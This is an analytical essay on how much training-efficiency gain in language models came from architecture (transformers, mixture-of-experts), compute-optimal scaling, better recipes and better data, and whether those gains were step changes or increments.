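At equal compute, a sparse model also trains on more text, 4.6 times as much in the 2-billion-parameter comparison. Li and colleagues therefore tried repeating a smaller dataset, so that both kinds of model learned from the same text. The MoE models still reached a lower error than the dense ones, but repetition hurt their factual knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter MoE model's score on MMLU fell from 32.9 to 24.6 percent, below the dense model's 31.3 percent. Part of the saving in compute therefore depends on having more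 good text, which may be scarce.

### Where the twofold estimate comes from

Gundlach and colleagues took their estimate of a twofold gain from the literature because routing is hard to get working at the small scale of their experiments. They treated 2 as an upper limit and applied it at every scale. Their evidence includes an image study that found a gain slightly below 2 and a 2024 language study that found substantially less. They also cited equal-parameter experiments by Li and colleagues, which they interpreted as showing that a mixture-of-experts model matches a dense model that uses roughly twice the compute. They gave little weight to a study with larger gains because it did not compare models at equal compute.

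The experiments with equal total parameters don't show that the gain is at most 2, because a developer who cares only about compute would add more experts. But 2 is a fair figure for less sparse designs. With a quarter of the experts active and somewhat larger experts, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 2.1 at 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition stops in 2023, before research on very small experts appeared.

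The claim that the gain is constant across scales is harder to defend. Forethought argues that the gain grows with scale and is probably above 2-fold, citing the 7-fold and 20-fold estimates. Both studies found that the gain grows, but only the 7-fold estimate is backed by a large test. No single formula yet establishes how the gain changes with scale. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier scaling laws, none of which includes all four of total parameters, active parameters, training tokens and granularity.

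### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* calculates a gain of about 11-fold by comparing the chip time used to train two finished models. DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 2.788 million hours, while Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with comparable or worse performance, took 30.84 million.

This ratio can't be attributed to mixture-of-experts alone, because it reflects every difference in how the two companies built and trained their models. It also compares chip hours rather than operations. Meta used H100 chips while DeepSeek used the less capable H800, and correcting for that would make the ratio larger. DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic at lower precision, which fits more operations into each hour, and correcting for that would make the ratio smaller. DeepSeek's model also has a more efficient form of attention, and the two companies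 trained on different text.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* acknowledges these problems and prefers the 7-fold figure for the Switch Transformer. That figure isolates the effect of the architecture, but it depends on the overtrained T5-Base. The paper also mentions DeepSeekMoE, a 16-billion-parameter model that matched the dense LLaMA2 7B with 40 percent of the compute. This would be a 2.5-fold gain, but the two models again come from different developers.

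### From the 2017 layer to wide use

The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google put a sparse version between the layers of an LSTM, and the resulting translation system was one of those the first transformer was compared against. Most language models still stayed dense for years. In 2021, *Switch Transformers* listed complexity, communication overhead between chips, and unstable training as obstacles to adoption.

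Communication is a problem because the experts are spread over many chips. Each token has to travel to the chip that holds its expert, and the result has to travel back. Sending every token to one expert instead of two reduces this traffic. Clark and colleagues found that halving the number of experts per token made training almost twice as fast.

Training was unstable partly because of number formats. Switch models failed to train in a fast 16-bit format, while 32-bit numbers worked but were slower. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the router kept training stable at the full 16-bit speed of 1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 for 32-bit numbers throughout. Making the initial parameters smaller also helped, reducing the standard deviation of the loss across three runs early in training from 0.68 to 0.01.

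These fixes made it possible to train MoE models with more than a trillion parameters by 2021, but didn't settle whether such models were worth training. The 2022 finding that gains shrink as models grow gave reason to doubt it, and Clark and colleagues recommended routing only for models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters. Idle experts also took up memory, which was a further deterrent. In 2025, Li and colleagues still cited LLaMA, Qwen and the first DeepSeek models as widely used dense designs.

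By July 2025, Tian and colleagues were calling MoE a dominant architecture for large language models. In the eight years since the 2017 MoE layer, developers had made routing stable, reduced the traffic between chips and learned to use many small experts. Compute budgets had also grown, which would have made switching to MoE more beneficial if the gain does increase with scale.

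## Separating model changes from better data

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 differed in their training text as well as their architecture, which makes the effect of architecture hard to isolate. The same problem affects any rise in efficiency over time, because developers improve both their data and their networks, and better text lets even an unchanged network reach a given score with less compute. Researchers have to train old and new networks on the same text to find out how much the networks contributed.

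A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that models in the 2021 Gopher family needed about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a passage. Comparing them by date alone would misleadingly suggest that methods became ten times less efficient in two years. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the essay, suspects the gap came from the training text. Gopher's included 2.1 terabytes of books, while the collection used for the other two families included about 0.1 terabytes. DeepMind's better tuning of Gopher could also explain the gap, and nobody has tested either explanation.

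Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. His main example is that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He credits a larger dataset with many synthetic examples that resemble benchmark questions. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better than Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and he proposes testing his claim by training an old and a new recipe on both old and new data, with compute fixed.

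### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public training recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered with a trained classifier to keep text that improves models.

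They trained combinations of recipe and dataset at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer and passage length. For each combination and budget, they looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens. They compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than by loss, because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data. The 10¹⁹ FLOP in the table is the budget of the older recipe or dataset.

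| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 |
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

(The total of 15 is the yearly figure compounded over six years.)

Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations. But independent gains in compute should multiply to 3.7 × 12 = 44, about three times the joint gain. Even the top of the joint range compounds to only 20. The gains therefore overlap when measured in compute, although they add up well in scores. One possible reason is that the match in the joint comparison falls below 10¹⁸ FLOP, where models score closer to guessing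 and improvements may show up less.

### How far to trust the split

The result for data depends heavily on the benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a later collection that includes patents, legal opinions, computer code and scientific papers, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A test of programming or legal knowledge could have put The Pile ahead. The NeoX recipe also did worse than GPT-2 on the benchmarks at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it had lower loss on held-out web text.

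The recipe figure has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the learning rate and other settings. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and training length and fitted a formula to the results. For OLMo-2 they used Ai2's published settings for small models. When they checked the learning rates at one budget, the rates were at or near their best values. But Patel and Han didn't tune every setting, and they expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger than their error bars.

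The experiment leaves out new tokenizers, synthetic data, examples written by experts, and everything after pretraining. It also doesn't count Llama 3's more compact form of attention as a gain, because that change saves memory when people use the model. Patel and Han cite these omissions and the experiment's small scale as reasons why their joint rate is well below the usual estimate of threefold a year.

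The experiment also excludes the large architectural changes. GPT-2 and OLMo-2 are both dense transformers, so the model-side gain of 3.7 includes neither the move from LSTMs to transformers nor mixture-of-experts (MoE). It also excludes compute-optimal scaling, because the experiment used a well-proportioned model even for the GPT-2 recipe. Adding MoE alone could change the conclusion. The formula from Tian and colleagues' study of MoE models gives a gain of about 3.7 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the two gains multiplied fully, the model-side total would be about 14, slightly more than the gain from data. They would probably overlap somewhat, but data's threefold lead depends on ending the series with a dense model.

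### Model changes on fixed data

Other experiments keep the dataset fixed and change only the model. Sanderson and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on OpenWebText for 50,000 steps and counted the steps each variant needed to match the final loss of a plain version.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
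| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The paper classifies the first three changes as scale-invariant and reports a combined gain of up to 3.5. That gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so it was not invariant even over this narrow range. The runs also lasted only about a twelfth of the steps needed to fully train the larger model, so the gain may partly reflect how quickly a network starts to learn. The original 2017 transformer already had layer normalization, and of the three changes, only rotary encoding clearly saved operations compared with that design. FlashAttention saved time rather than operations, cutting the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

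The gain of 0.96 in the last row appears to be an error. In the larger model, sparse attention, which processes each token using only some of the earlier ones, ended with a lower loss than the plain version (3.42 against 3.54). By the paper's definition, its gain should therefore be above 1. This makes the 0.96 poor evidence for how the benefit of sparse attention changes with scale.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives a much larger figure, a 31-fold speedup. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using a fixed dataset and eight GPUs. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By METR's classification, ideas taken directly from existing papers and software sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted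 ideas by 3.0 and new inventions by 1.6.

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Hans Gundlach, who also led *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, analyzed the same records. He estimates that almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 came from running them faster. The contest started from a design close to that of GPT-2, which was released in 2019, so he spreads the gain over the seven years since then and gets a factor of about 1.6 per year.

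That is well above the 1.24 from the crossed experiment. Contestants tune everything for one model size and one target, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale. OLMo-2 also predates the wide use of Muon, an optimizer invented in the speedrun and later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. But Gundlach found the speedrun's gains only slightly smaller at 1.5 billion parameters. The yearly gain from model changes at this scale is probably between the two figures, since the speedrun shows what intensive optimization can achieve and the crossed experiment tests recipes that developers published for general use.

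### The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2

Cost comparisons also reflect cheaper chips and better use of them. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported that nanochat, his small training program, could produce a model for about $73 that outscores GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. In a post quoted by Simon Willison (2026), he puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, from 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for a week at $8 an hour each. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years.

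Byrnes suggested how that total might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Calculated from a general trend of 30 percent a year |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 | Guess, informed by published experiments |
| Optimizations, such as faster code | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess, equal to what the other three leave over |
| Total | 600 | Reported training times and prices |

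Only the total is based on training runs. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, offers the breakdown as a plausibility check and says he didn't examine it closely. He attributes a large factor to data because nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully filtered collection of educational pages, and CORE tests the kind of knowledge those pages contain.

Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data both affect the number of operations, so they can be checked together. According to nanochat's documentation, the $73 run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-2's total is less certain because OpenAI didn't report how many times the model went through its data. Gundlach uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion tokens, or about ten passes, which implies 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 21 times the nanochat run's total. An estimate in Epoch AI's database assumes 20 passes and comes to about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 44 times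 the run's total. Byrnes's two factors multiply to 40, near the higher ratio. If the lower ratio is right, hardware and optimizations together must account for a factor of 28 rather than 15.

An earlier replication of GPT-2 helps to separate data from algorithms. In 2024, Karpathy matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $672 by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. This took at most 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is at least 3.3 times less than the ten-pass estimate for GPT-2 and at least 7 times less than the other estimate. Gundlach attributes this reduction to better text and to not repeating the same text many times. Nanochat then reduced compute by up to another 6.2-fold with the same kind of data, so most of that reduction presumably came from changes to the model and its training. The division is rough because the two steps use different tests,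 but it suggests that algorithms may have contributed as much as data did.

Part of the data factor also reflects the amount of data rather than its quality. OpenAI could have collected more web pages in 2019 without better filtering, and would have had less need to repeat them. Gundlach estimates that better quality gives a 2- to 4-fold gain at a fixed dataset size.

### What remains for architecture after the transformer

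When data is held fixed, the efficiency gains from changes to dense transformers since GPT-2 look modest. The crossed experiment's 3.7-fold gain includes optimizers, initialization and learning-rate schedules as well as architecture, so architecture's share must be smaller. Gundlach and colleagues credit scale-invariant innovations with a 2.6-fold gain up to 2023, most of which comes from the twofold gain they allow for mixture-of-experts. Byrnes estimates that all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and compute-optimal scaling, probably gained less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. He first guessed 3- to 5-fold, then raised the figure after readers listed techniques he had missed.

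Patel and Han argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, not because it saved compute. As models and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and communication between chips slows training. Normalization in the right place, careful initialization and FlashAttention reduce these problems. A compute-equivalent gain captures little or none of the value of such work.

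Their experiment doesn't test this view, but some other evidence supports it. According to figures collected by a reader of Byrnes's essay, training used 30 percent of the chip's peak speed for Megatron-LM on one GPU in 2019, and 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs in 2024. Without better engineering, the share would probably have fallen sharply with such an increase in scale. Mixture-of-experts, which Patel and Han also put in this category, fits less well because it saves operations too.

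### Whether better data still helps at larger scale

The 12-fold gain from data may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit most from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long they were trained. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

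Filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. Larger models also tolerated junk surprisingly well. Some even improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order, perhaps because such documents still show which words occur together. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an earlier study of models trained on captioned images, found a similar pattern. Short training runs worked best with the top 10 percent of the data, while runs 20 times longer worked best with the top 30 percent.

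Filtering should still save compute for today's models, but probably by a smaller factor than in the crossed experiment. For a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would start to work better than training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample had 10 billion tokens.

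The newer datasets' advantage over OpenWebText could grow with scale, even as the benefit of filtering shrinks, because OpenWebText is small. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has 9 billion. A run of 10²² FLOP would need about 180 billion, or 20 passes through OpenWebText. Earlier work cited by Mohri and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes.

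Repeating the crossed experiment at 10²¹ or 10²² FLOP would show which effect is stronger, especially if it also compared old and new datasets cut to the same size. If the gain from the newer dataset at equal size fell toward 1 while the gain from recipes held steady, most of the gain attributed to better text in the small experiment would apply only to small models. Architecture's share of the progress since 2019 would then be larger than the ratio of 3.7 to 12 suggests.

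## Step changes or ordinary increments

The earlier changes look enormous compared with the slow improvement of dense transformers since 2019, but ordinary compared with the overall trend for language models. The table below converts the main estimates into years of progress at two rates. The faster rate, 2.83-fold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which estimates that the compute required to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The slower rate, 1.24-fold a year, is how fast published training recipes improved from 2019 to 2025 in the experiment that crossed seven recipes with seven datasets.

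| Change | Evidence | Compute (FLOP) | Gain | Years at 2.83-fold | Years at 1.24-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | ImageNet contest records | Not recorded | Unknown | | |
| Transformer | Translation, against an LSTM with similar training methods | 3 × 10¹⁹ | About 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer | Translation, against single networks of 2016 and 2017 | 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | 3 to 7 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 5 to 9 |
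| Transformer | Translation, against an LSTM system of 2014 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 61 | 4.0 | 19 |
| Transformer | Statistical model of published results | 10²⁵ | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.7) | 9 (6 to 18) |
| Transformer | Side-by-side training of small models | 10¹⁶ | 7.9 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Transformer | The same experiment, extrapolated to 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 352 | 5.6 | 27 |
| Compute-optimal scaling | Loss formula applied to four real models | 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ | 2 to 3 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 3 to 5 |
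| Compute-optimal scaling | Loss formula, for a developer who followed the 2020 rule exactly | 10²⁴ | 7.8 to 18 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 10 to 13 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Small models with equal compute and equal memory | 9 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Two large models trained for comparison | 10²² | 5 to 7 | 1.5 to 1.9 | 7 to 9 |
| Mixture-of-experts | Scaling formula for very small experts | 10²⁰ | 20 | 2.9 | 14 |

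A gain counts as a step change if it equals at least ten years of progress. At the faster rate, 2.83-fold a year, that requires a 33,000-fold gain, and no gain in the table comes near ten years. At the slower rate, 1.24-fold a year, it requires only an 8.6-fold gain, and about half of the estimates are close to ten years or above it. The choice of rate therefore matters far more than the exact size of any gain.

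The size of a discontinuity also depends on how much time passed before the jump. The 61-fold gain is that of a 2017 transformer over a 2014 system, so three years of progress would have been expected anyway. Subtracting those three years leaves a discontinuity of 1 year of progress at the faster rate and 16 years at the slower one.

The table gives no years for AlexNet, the 2012 change, because nobody knows how much compute it saved. AI Impacts put AlexNet 3 to 6 years ahead of the earlier trend in error rates, after subtracting the year that had passed. Error rates fall partly because researchers use more compute, so a comparable figure for the transformer has to include compute growth in the trend. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. With efficiency also growing 2.83-fold a year, effective compute grew about 11.6-fold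 a year, which makes the transformer's 7.2-fold gain worth 0.8 years. By this measure AlexNet was the larger break, although the trend before it rests on only two contests.

### A trend that contains the jump

The faster rate is an average over a period that includes the transformer. A large jump raises that average, which makes the jump look smaller by comparison. This affects the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of progress. The calculation divides the logarithm of the transformer's gain, a factor of 7, by the logarithm of the total gain over nine years, a factor of about 20,000 that includes the transformer's gain. The result is 20 percent of the nine years, or 1.8 years.

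Taking the transformer out of the total before calculating the yearly rate gives these results:

| Transformer's gain | Total gain | Yearly rate with the transformer | Yearly rate without it | Years, by the first rate | Years, by the second rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 22,000 in 9 years | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 61 | 22,000 in 9 years | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 352 | 3,360 in 11 years | 2.1 | 1.2 | 7.9 | 29 |

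The correction changes the answer completely if the transformer was most of the total, but hardly matters if it was a small part. The last row uses Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated figures. Their innovations other than the transformer amount to a 1.23-fold gain a year, almost the same as the crossed experiment's 1.24. The match is partly luck, because the two figures cover different innovations in different years.

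The slower rate has the opposite defect. It comes from an experiment that left out the large changes, so any large change will look like a step by comparison. It also leaves out better data, which was part of the progress language model users saw each year. The rate is suitable for comparing the transformer with later adjustments to it, but not for judging how far ahead of schedule the transformer put the field.

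The best baseline for the transformer's gain would be the rate of progress in language models just before 2017, but there are too few results from those years to measure it. The nearest substitute is the rate for image classifiers that matched AlexNet, which became about 1.7 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2019 without using transformers. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gain equals 3.7 years of progress and a 61-fold gain equals 7.7 years. Images may have progressed at a different speed from text, but this rate at least excludes the transformer's own gain. If the transformer's gain when it appeared was around 7-fold, it probably equaled two to four years of progress. That is a big change by the field's standards, but well short of a ten-year discontinuity.

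### The case for increments

*Algorithmic progress in language models* finds no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer's release, and the rate may even have risen slightly. If the transformer had been a singular event, progress should have slowed once the field had absorbed it. Such a slowdown could also explain why algorithms account for a smaller share of the improvement in later models, but Ho and colleagues are more convinced by the simpler explanation that spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved.

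The transformer also had clear precursors. Researchers added attention to LSTM translation systems in 2014, three years before the transformer, and some networks in between already let the words of a single text attend to each other. Efficiency gains in translation also came in stages. The transformer's gain was 61-fold over the 2014 system but 9-fold over GNMT, which already had attention, so on a logarithmic scale nearly half of the 61-fold gain came before the transformer. This division is rough because the two comparisons use different transformers and different target scores.

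The speed of adoption is better evidence of whether progress was gradual than the existence of precursors, because an old idea can suddenly become useful. Mixture-of-experts was proposed in 1991 but took decades to become the usual design for large language models. Image recognition researchers switched to deep networks within about a year of AlexNet. The 2012 change is therefore the hardest of the four to describe as gradual, even though similar networks had already won smaller contests.

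Several of the gains were also small in small training runs. The transformer's gain was only about 8-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 2020 rule for dividing a compute budget was nearly optimal at the scale its creators had tested, which may be why nobody corrected it until 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers found it soon after it began to matter. Another reason the essay gives for the delay is that finding the error took an expensive series of large runs.

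### The case for steps

The strongest evidence for step changes comes from the breakdown of progress by Gundlach and colleagues. They find a 3,360-fold total gain, of which two changes, the move from LSTMs to an early transformer and the move to compute-optimal scaling, together account for a factor of 1,309. That is 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, with 72 percent from the transformer and 16 percent from compute-optimal scaling. Everything else they measured or took from the literature, including mixture-of-experts, accounts for the remaining 12 percent.

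Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress was "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. But only one of their two large changes was a change of architecture, while the other corrected a mistaken rule. It is also hard to establish a pattern of long quiet periods from two events in eleven years.

The two large changes' share of the gain depends less on the assumed scaling exponents than the total does. The most extreme assumptions Gundlach and colleagues make about those exponents reduce the total gain to 17-fold. If the smaller innovations still contribute 2.6-fold, the two large changes make up 66 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The share also depends on what the list leaves out. The total excludes better data and tokenizers because they consider the published estimates too uncertain.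 Including their rough figures, 3-fold for data and 1.6-fold for tokenizers, lowers the share from 88 to 74 percent.

The gains are also smaller and less concentrated in the transformer for small models. For these models, the same list of innovations yields a 76-fold gain. The transformer contributes about 6-fold, or 41 percent of the total on a log scale, compared with 61 percent at the 2023 budget. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP the whole period may have brought only a 20-fold gain, while ten years of Moore's law brought a 32-fold gain.

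### One invention that looks like years of progress

The two accounts are compatible if a method's advantage grows with compute. In Byrnes's example, the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 compute budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets, and nobody improves any algorithm in between. Someone who measures progress from the LSTM will find an extra tenfold gain over seven years, or about 39 percent a year (Byrnes gives 50 percent). This looks like steady improvement even though the only invention came at the start.

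The measured exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, allow an estimate of how large this effect was. If the transformer's budget grows 4.1-fold a year, its gain over the LSTM grows each year by a factor of

4.1^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ 1.7

If the LSTM's budget grows 4.1-fold instead, the factor is 4.1^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about 1.5. From 2017 to 2023, compute growth alone would have multiplied the transformer's advantage by between 11 and 27. This would explain why the statistical models show no slowdown after 2017, since laboratories kept gaining more from the transformer as they used more compute.

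Forethought used the first version of the Gundlach study to estimate how much efficiency would have improved from 2017 to 2025 without the extra spending. The gain was 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute and 155-fold with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which means efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer's advantage at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The revised study has since halved the estimated total for 2023, so the 21,400 figure is probably too high, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on its exact value.

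A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that the statistical method might avoid this mistake because its data include models of many sizes from many years. If a later model were no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the formula should show no progress. This is right in principle, but as the reader acknowledged, later models nearly always used more compute, so the data contain few such pairs. The formula also gives transformers and LSTMs the same scaling exponents, so it can't attribute to the transformer an advantage that grows with scale. According to Byrnes, Anson Ho, a lead author on the statistical study, has largely accepted the criticism of the method.

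The crossed experiment provides a partial check because it held compute fixed. If growing compute produced much of the apparent progress, recipes should improve slowly at a constant budget, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP they improved by only 24 percent a year. Better data raised the total to 57 percent, still well below the 183 percent of the usual trend. These results fit the idea that one large change followed by rapid growth in compute can look like a steady stream of inventions, but they can't rule out that newer recipes have an advantage that appears only in larger models.

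The transformer brought a large but incremental efficiency gain when it appeared, though it may account for most of the efficiency gains that laboratories had accumulated by 2023. Whether to call it a step change depends on which measure matters for the purpose.

### The choice of reference algorithm

If gains grow with compute, even the rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way but trained with more compute each year. They measure this same series against different reference algorithms. Against LSTMs, the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 percent a year. Against dense transformers, the gain is 2-fold at both the start and the end, so it does not grow.

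The published exponents give 48 percent when the LSTM's budget grows and 73 percent when the transformer's grows, so the 63 percent lies between them.

The results are stranger when the reference is a transformer that follows the 2020 rule for dividing its compute budget. The gain from correcting the rule shrinks until the budget reaches about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and grows after that. If budgets started at 10¹⁷ FLOP and grew 4.1-fold a year, with no change in algorithms, measured progress would be negative for about three years and would later exceed 60 percent a year.

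The 0 percent figure holds only if the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant. The Ant Group formula, in which the gain rises with compute, implies growth of about 15 percent a year against dense transformers. Even so, a series measured against its own design always shows zero progress.

This also limits what can be inferred about current models from an old trend. A trend measured against LSTMs could continue for years while developers discovered nothing that improved on the model they already had. A yearly rate is therefore a poor unit for judging whether gains were steps or increments unless it is reported with the reference algorithm and the growth in compute. The years in the first table have the same weakness.

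### Amodei's multipliers and Byrnes's objection

Published research may miss many innovations because companies keep much of their work secret. Amodei, who works at a leading laboratory, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every such company regularly finds "compute multipliers", improvements that give the same performance for less money. He says that small ones (about 1.2-fold) are frequent, medium ones (about 2-fold) occur sometimes, and very large ones (about 10-fold) occur once in a while. He guesses that their combined effect is about fourfold a year.

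At that rate, a 1.2-fold multiplier equals about seven weeks of progress, a 2-fold multiplier six months, and a 10-fold multiplier 20 months. A fourfold gain in a year would take between seven and eight 1.2-fold multipliers, or two 2-fold ones. Even a 10-fold multiplier is an increment by the ten-year standard, although it would match the transformer's gain in most small-scale measurements.

Amodei treats DeepSeek-V3, which drew wide attention for its low cost, as an ordinary point on this curve. After about a year at the usual pace, a model as good as the leading American ones should cost three to four times less. DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse than those models, generously by a factor of 2 in his estimate, so a model up to eight times cheaper would have been on trend. He also credits DeepSeek with genuine innovations, including in mixture-of-experts. His company competes with DeepSeek,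 and he was arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play the model down, but his arithmetic is still a fair test. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, against DeepSeek's reported 6 million. If "a few" means three, DeepSeek-V3 was five times cheaper, which is within the trend.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the fourfold annual rate. Compounded over the seven years or so that Amodei had worked mainly on transformers, it comes to about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes doesn't believe that algorithms improved nearly that much. He suspects that some gains are counted twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their peak speed. The company doubles the number of chips, but problems with the connections between them cut the figure to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The company can now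 do twice as much computation as before. If it counts the recovery from 40 to 60 as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain on top of the doubled chips, it will claim a threefold improvement.

In Byrnes's other example, a new chip can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. Engineers adapt the training method to use them, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The company may count this saving as algorithmic progress, even though anyone who tracks chip prices has already counted it as hardware progress.

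Some readers replied that Amodei had given fourfold as the current rate, not as an average over seven years. His text supports them, because he cites a 2020 result of 1.68-fold a year for image classifiers and says the pace has probably sped up since. A rate that stayed at 1.68 until 2020 and then rose smoothly to 4 by 2025 would total about 330-fold over the seven years. Byrnes regards anything below 3,000 as too charitable a reading, partly because three 10-fold multipliers would already make 1,000.

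The small improvements to the transformer gained less together than the product of their separate gains, so a company that found every multiplier Amodei describes could still gain much less than their product.

Byrnes has a good case on hardware. Amodei says that new chips shift the cost curve in the same way as better algorithms, and before giving his own figure he notes that the 2020 figure left out hardware. If his fourfold rate includes chips that deliver 30 percent more computation per dollar each year, about threefold a year remains for everything else, which would be close to the usual estimate for language models. Without a list of the multipliers, nobody outside the company can check how much of that remainder comes from architecture.

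### What Christiano and Yudkowsky drew from the transformer

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposed a test of gradual progress. He would be surprised if a clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute. Compute budgets grew about fourfold each year, so an innovation would have to be worth more than about a year of spending growth to surprise him. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have exceeded that threshold. Christiano, who read the original translation results as a 10- to 100-fold gain, agreed that it would have.

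He conceded more than the evidence required, because his threshold falls within the 3 to 7 range of gains over single networks. The 2017 translation results alone don't refute a belief in gradual progress.

Christiano didn't think one large gain settled the matter, because he expected big wins to shrink as a field grows and a small team has less chance of finding something everyone else has missed. He saw AlexNet and the transformer as wins by groups that were small relative to the rest of their fields, and he thought the transformer was a much smaller jump than AlexNet. Yudkowsky expected more wins of the transformer's size. In his view, techniques tend to reach a limit beyond which extra compute stops helping, and only a new technique gets past it. He thought the older methods would probably have failed outright, or leveled off, at the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first large transformer.

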